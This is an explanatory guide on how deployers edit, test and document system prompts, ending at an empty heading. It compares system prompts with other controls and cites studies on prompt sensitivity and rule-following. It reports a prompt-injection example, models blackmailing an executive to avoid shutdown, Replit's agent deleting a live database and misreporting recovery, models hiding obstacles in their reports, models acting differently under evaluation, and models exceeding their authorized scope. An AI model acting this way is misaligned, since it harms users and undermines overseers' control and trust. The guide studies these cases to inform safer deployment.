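# System prompts as a deployer's control over model behavior: how to edit, test and document them

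## What a system prompt is and what else a deployer can change

A system prompt is text in ordinary language that a language model receives before each conversation. It typically sets a role and a tone, lists things the model must not do and explains how to use any tools it has. Users normally don't see it. Most companies that offer an AI product did not train the model inside it. A *provider*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model and offers it to others. A *deployer*, such as a shop, a bank or a public body, builds a product for users on that model. When the product misbehaves, the deployer usually tries editing the system prompt first. A *prompt patch* is an edit to the system prompt that corrects a particular behavior without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

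Researchers disagree about how much control such edits give. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions. Several praise prompts as a way to reconfigure a system immediately, without retraining. Others warn that being able to read an instruction does not make the model's response predictable.

### How a conversation reaches the model

An application sends the user's words to the model as part of a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The model reads the whole list from the top every time it answers. OpenAI's models take input in four roles. The system message comes from OpenAI, the developer message from the deployer, and the user message from the person typing, while a tool message contains whatever a tool returned, such as a web page or a database record. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026)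 ranks them in that order, from most to least trusted, and the company trains its models to follow the more trusted message when two conflict. In the paper's example, a developer message tells a math tutor not to give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer. The correct reply starts to factor the equation and leaves the last step to the student.

Terminology for system prompts varies. OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024), which sets out how its models should behave, renamed the "system" role "developer" and used "platform" for the role of OpenAI's own messages. Many people still call the deployer's text the "system message". The term "system prompt" covers standing instructions from either OpenAI or the deployer.

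The application, not the model, sets the role labels, so if a customer types "this is a message from the developer", it is still a user message. Text that a tool brings in also keeps its label, whatever it says. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reprints an example in which a model looks up a basketball score and one of the search results contains an order to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. The order is labelled as tool output, which has the lowest privilege in the conversation, so the model should ignore it.

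Together the layers form a *prompt stack*. The provider sets the top layer, partly through written instructions and partly by training behavior into the weights. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules from defaults. Deployers and users can change the defaults but not the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. A hint from the context can be enough to change tone and style, but changing truthfulness or objectivity requires an explicit instruction. The deployer writes the layer below the provider's, and end users may add lasting preferences, which rank lowest among the standing instructions.

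A deployer cannot edit the provider's layer and usually cannot read all of it. The trained part does not exist as text, and most providers keep the written part confidential, though some now publish the prompts of their own products. Neumann and colleagues list the usual reasons for secrecy as protecting proprietary information, making attacks harder and preserving safety constraints. The model's answer can thus reflect instructions from several parties, none of whom sees the full stack. The cause of a fault may therefore lie in text that the deployer did not write and cannot read.

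### The other controls

The system prompt is one of seven things a deployer can change. The times in the table below are typical and exclude testing unless noted.

| Control | What it costs | How fast it takes effect | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Staff time; a small charge for every added line in every conversation | With the next request after release | Every deployer |
| Choice of model | A different price per request; retesting of every prompt | Hours to switch, often weeks to retest | Every deployer, among models still on offer |
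| Tool permissions | Engineering time; lost functions | With the next software release | Deployers whose product gives the model tools |
| Retrieved documents | A search system; upkeep of the documents | Once the search system has the new text | Deployers with documents of their own |
| Input and output filters | A fee or a second model; delay; wrongly blocked messages | Minutes to days | Every deployer, bought or home-made |
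| Fine-tuning | Training examples, computing time, a repeat for each new base model | Days to weeks | A shrinking group on closed models; anyone with an open-weight model and the hardware |
| Checks in ordinary code | Engineering time; works only for rules a program can test | With the next software release | Deployers who control the application around the model |

Editing a prompt can take longer than the table suggests. In its deprecation schedule, OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end of its service for storing customers' reusable prompts and told developers to move the text into their application code. Deployers who do so can change a prompt only as fast as they can release software, unless they build a separate store for prompts.

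A deployer can choose a model, but the provider may retire it, and switching to a newer one can break the product. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialized variants, but may give only two weeks for a preview model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents, which are systems in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It found teams whose prompts and tests were so closely fitted to one model's behavior that a newer model broke the product. One team kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason.

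Tool permissions determine what the model can do, whatever it writes. At one company Pan and colleagues interviewed, an agent writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. At another, the agent has the same access rights as the employee using it. A deployer can also add barriers in code, such as a rule-based check on every proposed change or a required human approval step.

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents when a question comes in and giving the model the relevant passages. A deployer can therefore correct an answer by fixing the help page behind it, without changing the prompt. Anthropic's *Glossary* notes that retrieval works only as well as the documents and the search. Filters sit outside the model and inspect its inputs or outputs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a gateway, in limited preview since November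 2026, that routes an agent's traffic through checkpoints, enforces access rules and safety policies there, and keeps a log.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on the deployer's own examples, and is the only control on the list that changes the weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method, adjusts only a small part of them. LoRA needs less data than full fine-tuning, but its maximum quality is lower, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Microsoft uses LoRA in Foundry, its service for building on models, which is available to Azure subscribers.

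On the largest providers' own platforms this option has narrowed sharply in 2026:

- OpenAI is winding its service down. Since May 7 it has accepted no organization that had not fine-tuned before, since July 2 it has also shut out those that had stopped using their tuned models, and after January 6, 2027 nobody will be able to start a training job. A tuned model runs until OpenAI retires the base model under it. For versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o that date is January 14, 2027.
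- Anthropic's standard programming interface does not offer fine-tuning, though the company invites interested customers to ask their contact. A side door used to exist at Amazon. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, in a single region. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* records the end of that model there on September 10, 2026.
- Google still offers it. Fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, while the release notes for the newer Gemini 4 models list their capabilities without mentioning tuning.

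Google's customers had to wait for supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 3 models. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a deployer explained that its live product ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down on June 17, 2026, and that no Gemini 3 model could yet replace it. A company can lose any behavior it has trained into a rented model when the provider retires that model. It can reuse the text of a system prompt with the next model, though the prompt may need new tests.

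### Is the prompt the main control?

The best evidence on practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and ran a survey between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams (70%) used models as the provider shipped them, with no training of their own. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for selected clients, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning. Seventeen of the 20 built on closed models. Teams said they avoided training because it takes a lot of work and they have to repeat it when a new model version comes out.

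The survey covered 86 systems in production or pilot use, though far fewer respondents answered some questions. Of the 53 who described how they made their system prompts, 34% wrote them by hand, 45% drafted them by hand with help from a language model, and 9% used software that searches for a better prompt automatically. In 52% of the systems, the prompt was under 500 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. That is less than a page at the 3.5 characters per token that Anthropic gives for English. A few prompts ran past 10,000 tokens, and in the interviews, such length was linked to products for outside clients, which need many guardrails.

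Prompting is far more common than fine-tuning among teams that build agents, but Pan and colleagues attribute reliability to the design of the whole system. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a predefined workflow, and 68% of the surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Teams with products for outside customers were stricter, fixing the sequence of actions and requiring approval at critical points. It therefore seems more accurate to call the prompt the main control over what the model writes than over the whole product, since permissions, workflows and code mainly control what happens next.

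The percentages are rough because the sample draws heavily on the researchers' own professional networks and on companies in the Americas. The researchers ask readers not to treat the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The closing of OpenAI's fine-tuning service has probably pushed more deployers towards prompts since the data were collected.

Even in its narrow form, the claim fails for some deployers. The clearest exception is a company that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The company can retrain the model when it likes, no provider can retire its copy, and no provider's message takes priority over its own. Behavior trained into the weights remains until the company trains it away. Three of the 20 teams had chosen open-weight models because of cost or rules on sensitive data, and one of them had tuned a model for infrastructure maintenance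 on processors the company already owned. Companies can also rent the hardware. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) announced managed training for models such as Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, aimed at developers without deep expertise. Speed can also be a reason to tune a model. Three of the four interviewed teams with a strict limit on response time had done so. Four cases are weak evidence, but a live chat assistant is the kind of product that has such a limit.

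### When the provider is also the deployer

Many of the best-documented prompt patches come from providers fixing their own products. After an update made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, excessively flattering, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. Neumann and colleagues traced a week of edits to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025, the month it adopted racist personas and produced hate speech. On July 9, xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 12, it added a similar line. On July 15, it removed an instruction about dry humor and vulgarity and added one telling Grok not to take its opinions from Musk, xAI or earlier versions of itself.

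These cases show that a provider can rewrite a product's instructions within days, but they are a weaker guide to what an ordinary deployer can expect. OpenAI and xAI write the top layer of instructions and can read every layer. They can also retrain the model, so a patch only has to work until the next version. A shop that rents the same model writes a lower layer, and its patch may have to work for as long as the shop uses the model.

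### An invented example: the refund assistant

Consider such a shop. It is invented, as are all the details that follow. An online retailer of household goods runs a support assistant on a closed model that it cannot fine-tune. The assistant has three tools: it can look up an order, search the shop's help pages and file a refund request, which a member of staff then approves or rejects. It cannot pay out money. The system prompt has five lines:

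> 1. You are the support assistant of an online shop for household goods. Be warm and brief.
> 2. Look up the order before you discuss it.
> 3. Customers can return unused items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. Final-sale items are not refundable.
> 4. Do what you can to leave every customer satisfied.
> 5. If you cannot solve a problem, offer to pass the conversation to a member of staff.

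A customer writes to a shop 41 days after her kettle was delivered and explains that she never opened the box because she was in the hospital. The shop's assistant looks up the order, sympathizes and promises her a full refund within five working days. Staff reject the request the next morning, so the customer has a written promise that the shop does not intend to keep. The support manager then reads 200 recent conversations about refunds. In 50 of them the customer had no right to a refund under the shop's policy, but the assistant promised one in 9 of those 50.

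The manager wants the assistant to state the rule, decline to promise the refund and offer to bring in a staff member. It should keep filing refund requests for customers who are within the policy and stay as friendly as before.

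## Deciding whether a prompt edit is the right repair

The support manager in the invented shop could add "never promise a refund" to the system prompt within the hour. Whether that is the right repair depends on why the assistant promises refunds. Adding a rule tends to work well when the prompt doesn't already have one. It works less well when another line in the prompt conflicts with it, and it is least reliable against behavior the model learned in training.

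### Finding the cause

The manager should first have a developer reproduce the fault by replaying the kettle conversation from the logs with the same model version, system prompt, settings and tool results. A model's output is partly random, so the fault may not appear in a single replay, and the developer needs to run dozens. The replays may also show that the prompt didn't cause the fault. If the order tool returned the wrong delivery date, or an old help page still gives customers 60 days, the assistant reasoned correctly from bad information and the shop should correct the data.

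Then the manager needs to calculate a rate. The 9 wrongful promises are 4.5% of the 200 conversations the manager read, but 18% of the 50 in which the assistant could have made that mistake. The higher rate is the one to track, because the lower one could fall just because more customers with valid claims wrote in.

With a rate in hand, the developer can change the prompt and see what moves. There are three likely causes.

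The fault may occur because the prompt doesn't cover the situation, so the model does whatever its training makes likely. To test this, the developer adds the missing rule or fact and replays the conversation. If the fault nearly disappears, the omission was the cause, and the edit is also the repair.

Two lines in the prompt may each be sensible but conflict in the same conversation. Deleting one and replaying the conversation will show the conflict. The repair is to remove one line or state which takes priority. Adding a third line that repeats the rule more forcefully leaves the conflict in place.

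The prompt may also be working against a trained habit. A sign of this is that the fault persists when the deployer cuts the prompt down to the one relevant rule, especially if it also appears in unrelated products built on the same model. A sentence in the prompt can still make the fault rarer, but removing the habit takes retraining or a different model. If the fault is an action, code can block it. A deployer can't always tell a trained habit from a conflict with the provider's hidden instructions, since both persist whatever the deployer deletes, but the available repairs are much the same.

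The shop's five-line prompt has two of these problems. The 30-day rule in line 3 conflicts with the instruction in line 4 to do what it can to leave every customer satisfied, since a customer who has just come out of the hospital will not be satisfied with a refusal. The assistant also needs to know that filing a refund request is not the same as granting one, and that staff make the decision, but the prompt doesn't explain either point.

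### A trained habit: OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in detail a habit that the company's models learned in training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors. The increase did not look alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause until mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

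This time the logs suggested that a system prompt was the cause. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension, though the part OpenAI has published does not mention creatures. Many deployers would have rewritten the prompt without investigating further.

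The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI compared outputs the model produced during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a scoring system rewards some answers over others. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended, unintentionally, to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without either word.

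The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that its rate rose by nearly the same proportion with the prompt as without it. The company had applied the reward only under Nerdy, but the style the model learned carried over to other conversations. Training on the model's own writing could then strengthen the habit. Answers with the habit earned high rewards, the model produced more of them, and some of its output went into the examples for a later round of training. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

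OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy from the comparison. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's developer message.

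Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reprints the instruction from the copy of the prompt that OpenAI posted on GitHub. The instruction, which appears twice in the prompt, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other animal or creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

It is hard to judge how well the instruction worked, because OpenAI gives no rate of mentions in Codex before and after it. The company did publish a command that starts Codex with every line containing "goblins" deleted from its instructions, so anyone could have run the same tasks with and without those lines and counted the mentions. The instruction did not change the model's weights and applied only to Codex, so every other company that built on the model had to notice the habit and write its own patch. Gizmodo describes chat logs posted by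 Barron Roth, a Google employee who ran other agents on GPT-5.5, in which at least one agent used the word "goblin" several times in one day.

The patch was also much broader than the fault, since it covers all animals. That does little harm in a coding tool, but in an app that writes bedtime stories, the same line might do more harm than the goblins.

### How much an instruction leaves behind

A stray goblin is harmless, but the same kind of patch looks different when the fault is dishonest reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its November models, has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model runs into an obstacle, such as a missing file, and doesn't mention the obstacle when it reports on its work. A shop's assistant would have the same fault if it failed to open an order and answered as though it had read the order.

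The two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but worse on this point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they more often failed to mention such obstacles in two tests, and that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. As with the goblins, a provider with full access to the weights released the model and patched the prompt in its own product. A deployer that builds a different product on GPT-6.2 should assume that it gets the unpatched behavior. It should also want to know the omission rate with the added instructions, because a "substantial" reduction could leave a rate of one in five or one in five hundred, and the deployer would treat those very differently.

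A good score on such a test may also overstate how well the patch works if the model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. Replays of real conversations are a partial defense because they look like the model's normal work.

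Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) measured the effect of prohibitions in a much harsher setting. The researchers gave 16 models from several providers control of a fictional company's email account. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. In one comparison, blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37% after the researchers added explicit instructions to the system prompt, including not to endanger people and not to use anyone's private affairs as leverage.

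So the prohibition prevented about three fifths of the blackmail, but 37% of the runs still ended in an act that the prompt unambiguously ruled out. The scenario was contrived, though. The researchers deliberately closed off the gentler options, and Anthropic had seen no such behavior in real use, so the 37% is not an estimate of how a support assistant will behave. Whether the model thinks it is being tested also matters. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test.

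Francesca Gomez's later study, *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), reused the blackmail scenario in 66,600 trials on ten models and got far better results with a different kind of intervention. Without any countermeasure, the models blackmailed in 38.73% of trials on average. The rate fell to 1.21% when they had an escalation channel under outside control that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, and to 0.85% when they also received emails about compliance. The two studies used different models and started from different rates, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an instruction works better when it gives the model an acceptable thing to do instead of only prohibiting the bad one. For the refund assistant, that would mean pairing the refusal with an offer to bring in a member of staff.

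Even 0.85% is not zero.

### When a remaining failure rate is tolerable

Whether a deployer can accept the remaining failures depends on how much harm one failure does and how many opportunities the model has to fail. If each opportunity carries the same independent probability *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* opportunities is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance reaches 95% after 300 opportunities. A busy product reaches 300 quickly, so its deployer should assume that the failure will happen and consider the consequences.

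A clumsy phrase does little harm. A wrong answer that staff notice the next morning requires an apology and perhaps some money. A remaining failure rate of 1% or 2% can be acceptable in these cases, provided someone is tracking it, but not where a single failure is very expensive or cannot be undone. The formula also doesn't account for people who want the model to fail. A customer who discovers that a certain story gets a refund will tell it again, and then the failure rate measured on ordinary conversations no longer applies.

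Jason Lemkin's experience with Replit's coding agent shows how much damage an agent can do when it ignores instructions. In July 2025 Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a freeze on changes and had told the agent repeatedly not to touch anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, and then told him that he could not restore it, although he later did. Lemkin described the events publicly as they happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

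Lemkin gave his orders in the conversation, a lower layer than the system prompt a deployer would use. Moving them to the system prompt probably would not have been an adequate repair, and Replit did not rely on that. Masad announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, it matters much less whether the agent obeys, because an agent working on the application does not have access to the live data.

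A rule belongs in code or permissions when a program can check it and a single breach could do serious harm. Examples include limits on spending, deletions and access to other customers' records. The prompt should still mention these limits so that the model doesn't offer something the code will block, but enforcement shouldn't depend on the prompt.

Code can compare a date with a deadline, but it can't easily determine whether a message is kind or whether "we'll get this sorted for you" is a promise. Rules that depend on these judgments have to stay in natural language, either in the prompt or in the instructions of a second model that checks the first one's answers. If too many failures remain, the deployer has to look at the model itself.

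### Changing the model, or waiting

Retraining can change a model's behavior more than a deployer should expect from rewording a prompt. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built the test itself, with a particular incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in mind, so the zero may not carry over to other tasks.

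For most deployers this option means switching to another model, which may bring new faults. For example, customers who upgraded from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 got a more capable model that was less forthcoming about what had gone wrong.

Another option is not to release. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dropped the model because it did not meet safety standards. A deployer can similarly stay on the old model while it remains available, or switch off one feature. For example, a shop whose assistant can't discuss refunds reliably can send every refund question to staff until the problem is fixed.

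### The case for editing the prompt anyway

Prompt edits still have advantages, mainly speed. An assistant that makes false promises to a shop's customers will keep making them until the shop fixes the problem. An edit that stops most of them today may prevent more harm than a perfect check that arrives in six weeks. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt first.

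An edit is also easy to reverse. If the new line makes things worse, the deployer can restore the old text, whereas undoing fine-tuning or a migration to another model takes much more work. The people who know the refund policy can read the edit too. A support manager can spot a mistake in a sentence about final-sale items, but probably not in a payment service's code, and certainly not in a model's weights.

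These reasons justify trying the prompt first more than they justify stopping there. Restoring the old text does not take back what the assistant told customers in the meantime. A readable rule can still have effects that no reader would foresee, as Anthropic learned from a word limit in the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code. And once a quick edit has stopped the complaints, there is little pressure to build the slower repair, so the stopgap becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

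### The decision for the refund assistant

In the invented shop, a developer replays the kettle conversation 200 times with the original prompt, and the assistant promises a refund in 40 replays (all figures here are invented). Removing line 4, about leaving every customer satisfied, reduces the number to 18. Adding a sentence explaining that staff decide on every refund reduces it further to 4, or 2%. The main causes therefore appear to be a conflict and a gap in the prompt, though the few remaining promises may come from a trained inclination to please.

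The engineers have also sent the manager a proposal for a spending limit in code. The refund tool would reject any request that is above $50 or is for an order delivered more than 30 days ago. The two repairs compare as follows.

| | Sentence in the prompt | Limit in the refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | What the assistant tells the customer | Which refunds can go through |
| Failures left | About 2% of replays | None, if the code and the order data are correct |
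| Time to release | The same day | The next software release |
| Effect on the kettle case | Probably prevents the promise | Blocks the request but not the promise |
| Main risk | Refusing customers who are within the policy | Blocking exceptions that staff would have approved |

The limit on the refund tool is the stronger control, but it would not have prevented the harm, which came from a sentence in the chat. The assistant cannot pay out money, and staff already rejected the kettle request. The limit might even have made matters worse, because staff would no longer have seen the request and the customer would have gone on waiting for her money.

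So the manager edits the prompt. Suppose 400 customers a month ask for refunds they aren't entitled to. The assistant would falsely promise 72 refunds a month at the old rate of 18%, and 8 at the new rate of 2%. If the average order is worth $40, the shop can honor all eight for $320, and the manager decides to do that instead of arguing with customers who have the promise in writing. The 2% estimate comes from replays of a single conversation, so the true rate could well be higher.

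In the next release, the engineers will make the order lookup tool return "eligible" or "not eligible", so that the assistant no longer has to work out the dates itself. The tool already has the delivery date and whether the item was on final sale. The engineers will leave the spending limit for later, but it must be in place before the shop can let the assistant pay refunds without a member of staff.

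## How wording, order and length change what an edit does

In the invented shop, telling the assistant that staff decide on every refund reduced false promises from 18 to 4 in 200 replays. The developer tried only one wording, in a very short prompt and on one conversation. Another sentence with the same meaning might have left 1 false promise, or 15. Such a difference would be an example of *prompt sensitivity*, the change in a model's behavior when the wording, order or format of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't.

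### Measuring sensitivity

To measure the effect of wording, a tester writes several versions of a prompt that mean the same thing, runs the same cases through each version and reports how much the results differ. The hard part is keeping the meaning fixed, and *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a careful way to do this. In its questions, a living being and an object are caught up in the same event, and the model must choose which to deal with first. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 questions, under instructions to keep every number, every physical detail and the order of the two options. Two other models independently checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning and that the wording had really changed, since a near copy would make any model look stable. Four models then answered both versions of the 262 questions that passed, and rewording produced no statistically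 reliable change in how often they put the living being first.

Testers often report the effect of wording as the gap between the best and worst wordings' scores. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports this gap for language models that play participants in behavioral studies. The simulation's score varied by up to 13.3 percentage points across three wordings of the same instructions, which was less than it varied across four designs of the simulated participant. Part of any such gap is random variation, so the tester should run the original wording at least twice as a baseline.

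### Whether sensitivity has shrunk

Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes the usual starting point for this topic, a study by Sclar and colleagues that first appeared in 2023. The researchers changed only superficial formatting, such as spacing, separators and capital letters, and the accuracy of some models moved by up to 76 percentage points.

Recent tests on larger models show much smaller effects. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) tested an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scores job descriptions from 1 to 5. Changing heading levels, emoji markers and the order of sections in the agent's prompt moved the average score by 0.08, which could easily be chance. In *KairosAgent* (2026), a paper on a forecasting system, rephrasing the tool policy in the system prompt raised accuracy in two domains and lowered it in a third, by at most 1.95 percentage points.

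Rewording a prompt can still greatly change how a small model behaves. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded the prompts of two older small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, acting as agents free to decide what to do. In an education scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all of them with another. Each wording had only ten runs, but chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference between none and all.

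A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by their exposure to automation, then tested three rewordings of the system prompt on 1,000 tasks. The new labels matched the original ones for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the tasks. Most of the disagreements were between neighboring levels of exposure, and some were probably ordinary randomness. Similarly, a shop that rewords its prompt could see the same rate of false promises but have different customers receive them.

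Sensitivity to formatting has probably shrunk a great deal in large models, but the comparison is loose because the newer studies used different tasks and measures from those of Sclar and colleagues. Some evidence also suggests that wording matters less than the setting a prompt describes. In tests of models' preferences between countries, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment context produced a significant shift in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. A deployer who copies a well-tested refund rule from a bank's assistant into a shop's assistant should therefore test it again, even if the wording stays the same.

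### Passing under every wording

To know how often a rule holds under every wording, a deployer needs a stricter measure than an average over wordings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called reliable@10. The test uses 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, plus nine variants of each. Each group of ten prompts scores 1 if the model passes all ten and 0 otherwise. Reliable@10 is the average score over the 541 groups.

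Of the 46 models tested, GPT-5 did best. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, fell from 61.6% to 27.9%.

These drops overstate how sensitive models are to wording alone, because only three of the nine variants rephrase the original. Another three add a requirement that doesn't interfere with the first, and the last three change the request itself, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Models did best on the rephrasings. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases. Ten attempts also give a model more chances to fail than one. Llama 3.3 70B passed a single run of the original prompt in 92.1% of cases. When Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times, it passed all ten runs in 85.6% of cases, and it passed the original and all nine variants in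 71.0%.

The drop from the ordinary score to reliable@10 depended heavily on the type of rule. On average over six models, the score for including a title fell by only 3.1 percentage points, while the score for avoiding certain words fell from 94.3% to 69.8%. A banned word is much easier to check for than a banned promise, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a prohibition is reliable because one version of it passed.

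The variants were all user prompts, but Dong and colleagues also tested changes to the system prompt. They tried the default, three personas, a Python programmer and a prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions better. Some personas cut reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One persona significantly reduced Qwen3-8B's reliability but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The encouragement to follow instructions didn't help. Deployers often put a personality at the top of a system prompt and a reminder to obey at the bottom. Neither seems to make a model follow instructions better, and the personality may make it less reliable.

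### Many rules at once

A model that rarely breaks any one rule will still often break at least one when there are many. If it follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it follows all *n* rules is 0.98ⁿ, which is 90% for five rules, 82% for ten and 67% for twenty. To follow all ten rules 95% of the time, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

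In practice, failures to follow different rules aren't independent. A confusing message can cause several failures at once, which makes perfect answers more common than the formula predicts. Adding rules can also make a model worse at following each one, which makes perfect answers rarer.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow many rules at once, using the system prompt of a text adventure game. They added between 1 and 20 guardrails, each requiring a specific piece of text under a specific condition, and then sent messages that triggered the guardrails one after another. Each model had 100 runs at each setting, and a run passed only if the model followed every guardrail. The pass rates of all five models approached zero as the number of guardrails grew, even though no rules conflicted and no message tried to trick the model. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason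 before it answers, did particularly well, but its pass rate also fell.

A model that keeps each of 20 independent rules 86% of the time will keep all 20 in only about 5% of runs, so a pass rate near zero doesn't mean that the model ignored most of its rules. The test also mixes the effect of more guardrails with the effect of a longer conversation, because more guardrails need more messages to trigger them.

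Many real prompts are long enough for this to matter. Mu and colleagues collected prompts from two public collections of custom assistants, OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt. They counted only rules with a clear pass or fail, so "be warm" would not qualify. By that standard, the invented shop's edited prompt has about five rules. If the assistant follows each one 98% of the time, it will break at least one in nearly 10% of conversations where all five apply.

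Newer models fail in the same way on longer lists. Eliav gave Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three other models between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, including word limits, required words and exact opening lines. At 80 rules, no model produced a single response that followed them all. Writing the rules as a Markdown list, plain text, prose or a table made no difference. A model that followed each of 80 rules 98% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect response about one time in five, so the models must have been less reliable than that on at least some of the rules.

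*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews related work, including IFScale, a benchmark that asks a model to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. At 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and most errors at high counts were omissions. Some models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost flawless up to a certain number of required words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. Deployers therefore can't assume that adding more rules is harmless just because earlier additions caused no trouble.

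Kutomanov also tried to quantify this limit by giving GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a set of rules, each for replacing one word with another, so that all rules were equally hard and none overlapped. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. These figures come from one old model and an artificial task, and applying a refund policy is harder than replacing a word.

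Kutomanov reports that on AgentIF, a benchmark that combines real agents' system prompts with user requests, the best model tested completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Results can also depend on how answers are checked. Harada and colleagues found that when models were given ten instructions at once, 65.7% of answers passed when a language model graded them, but only 21.3% passed when a program did.

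### Which rules fail first

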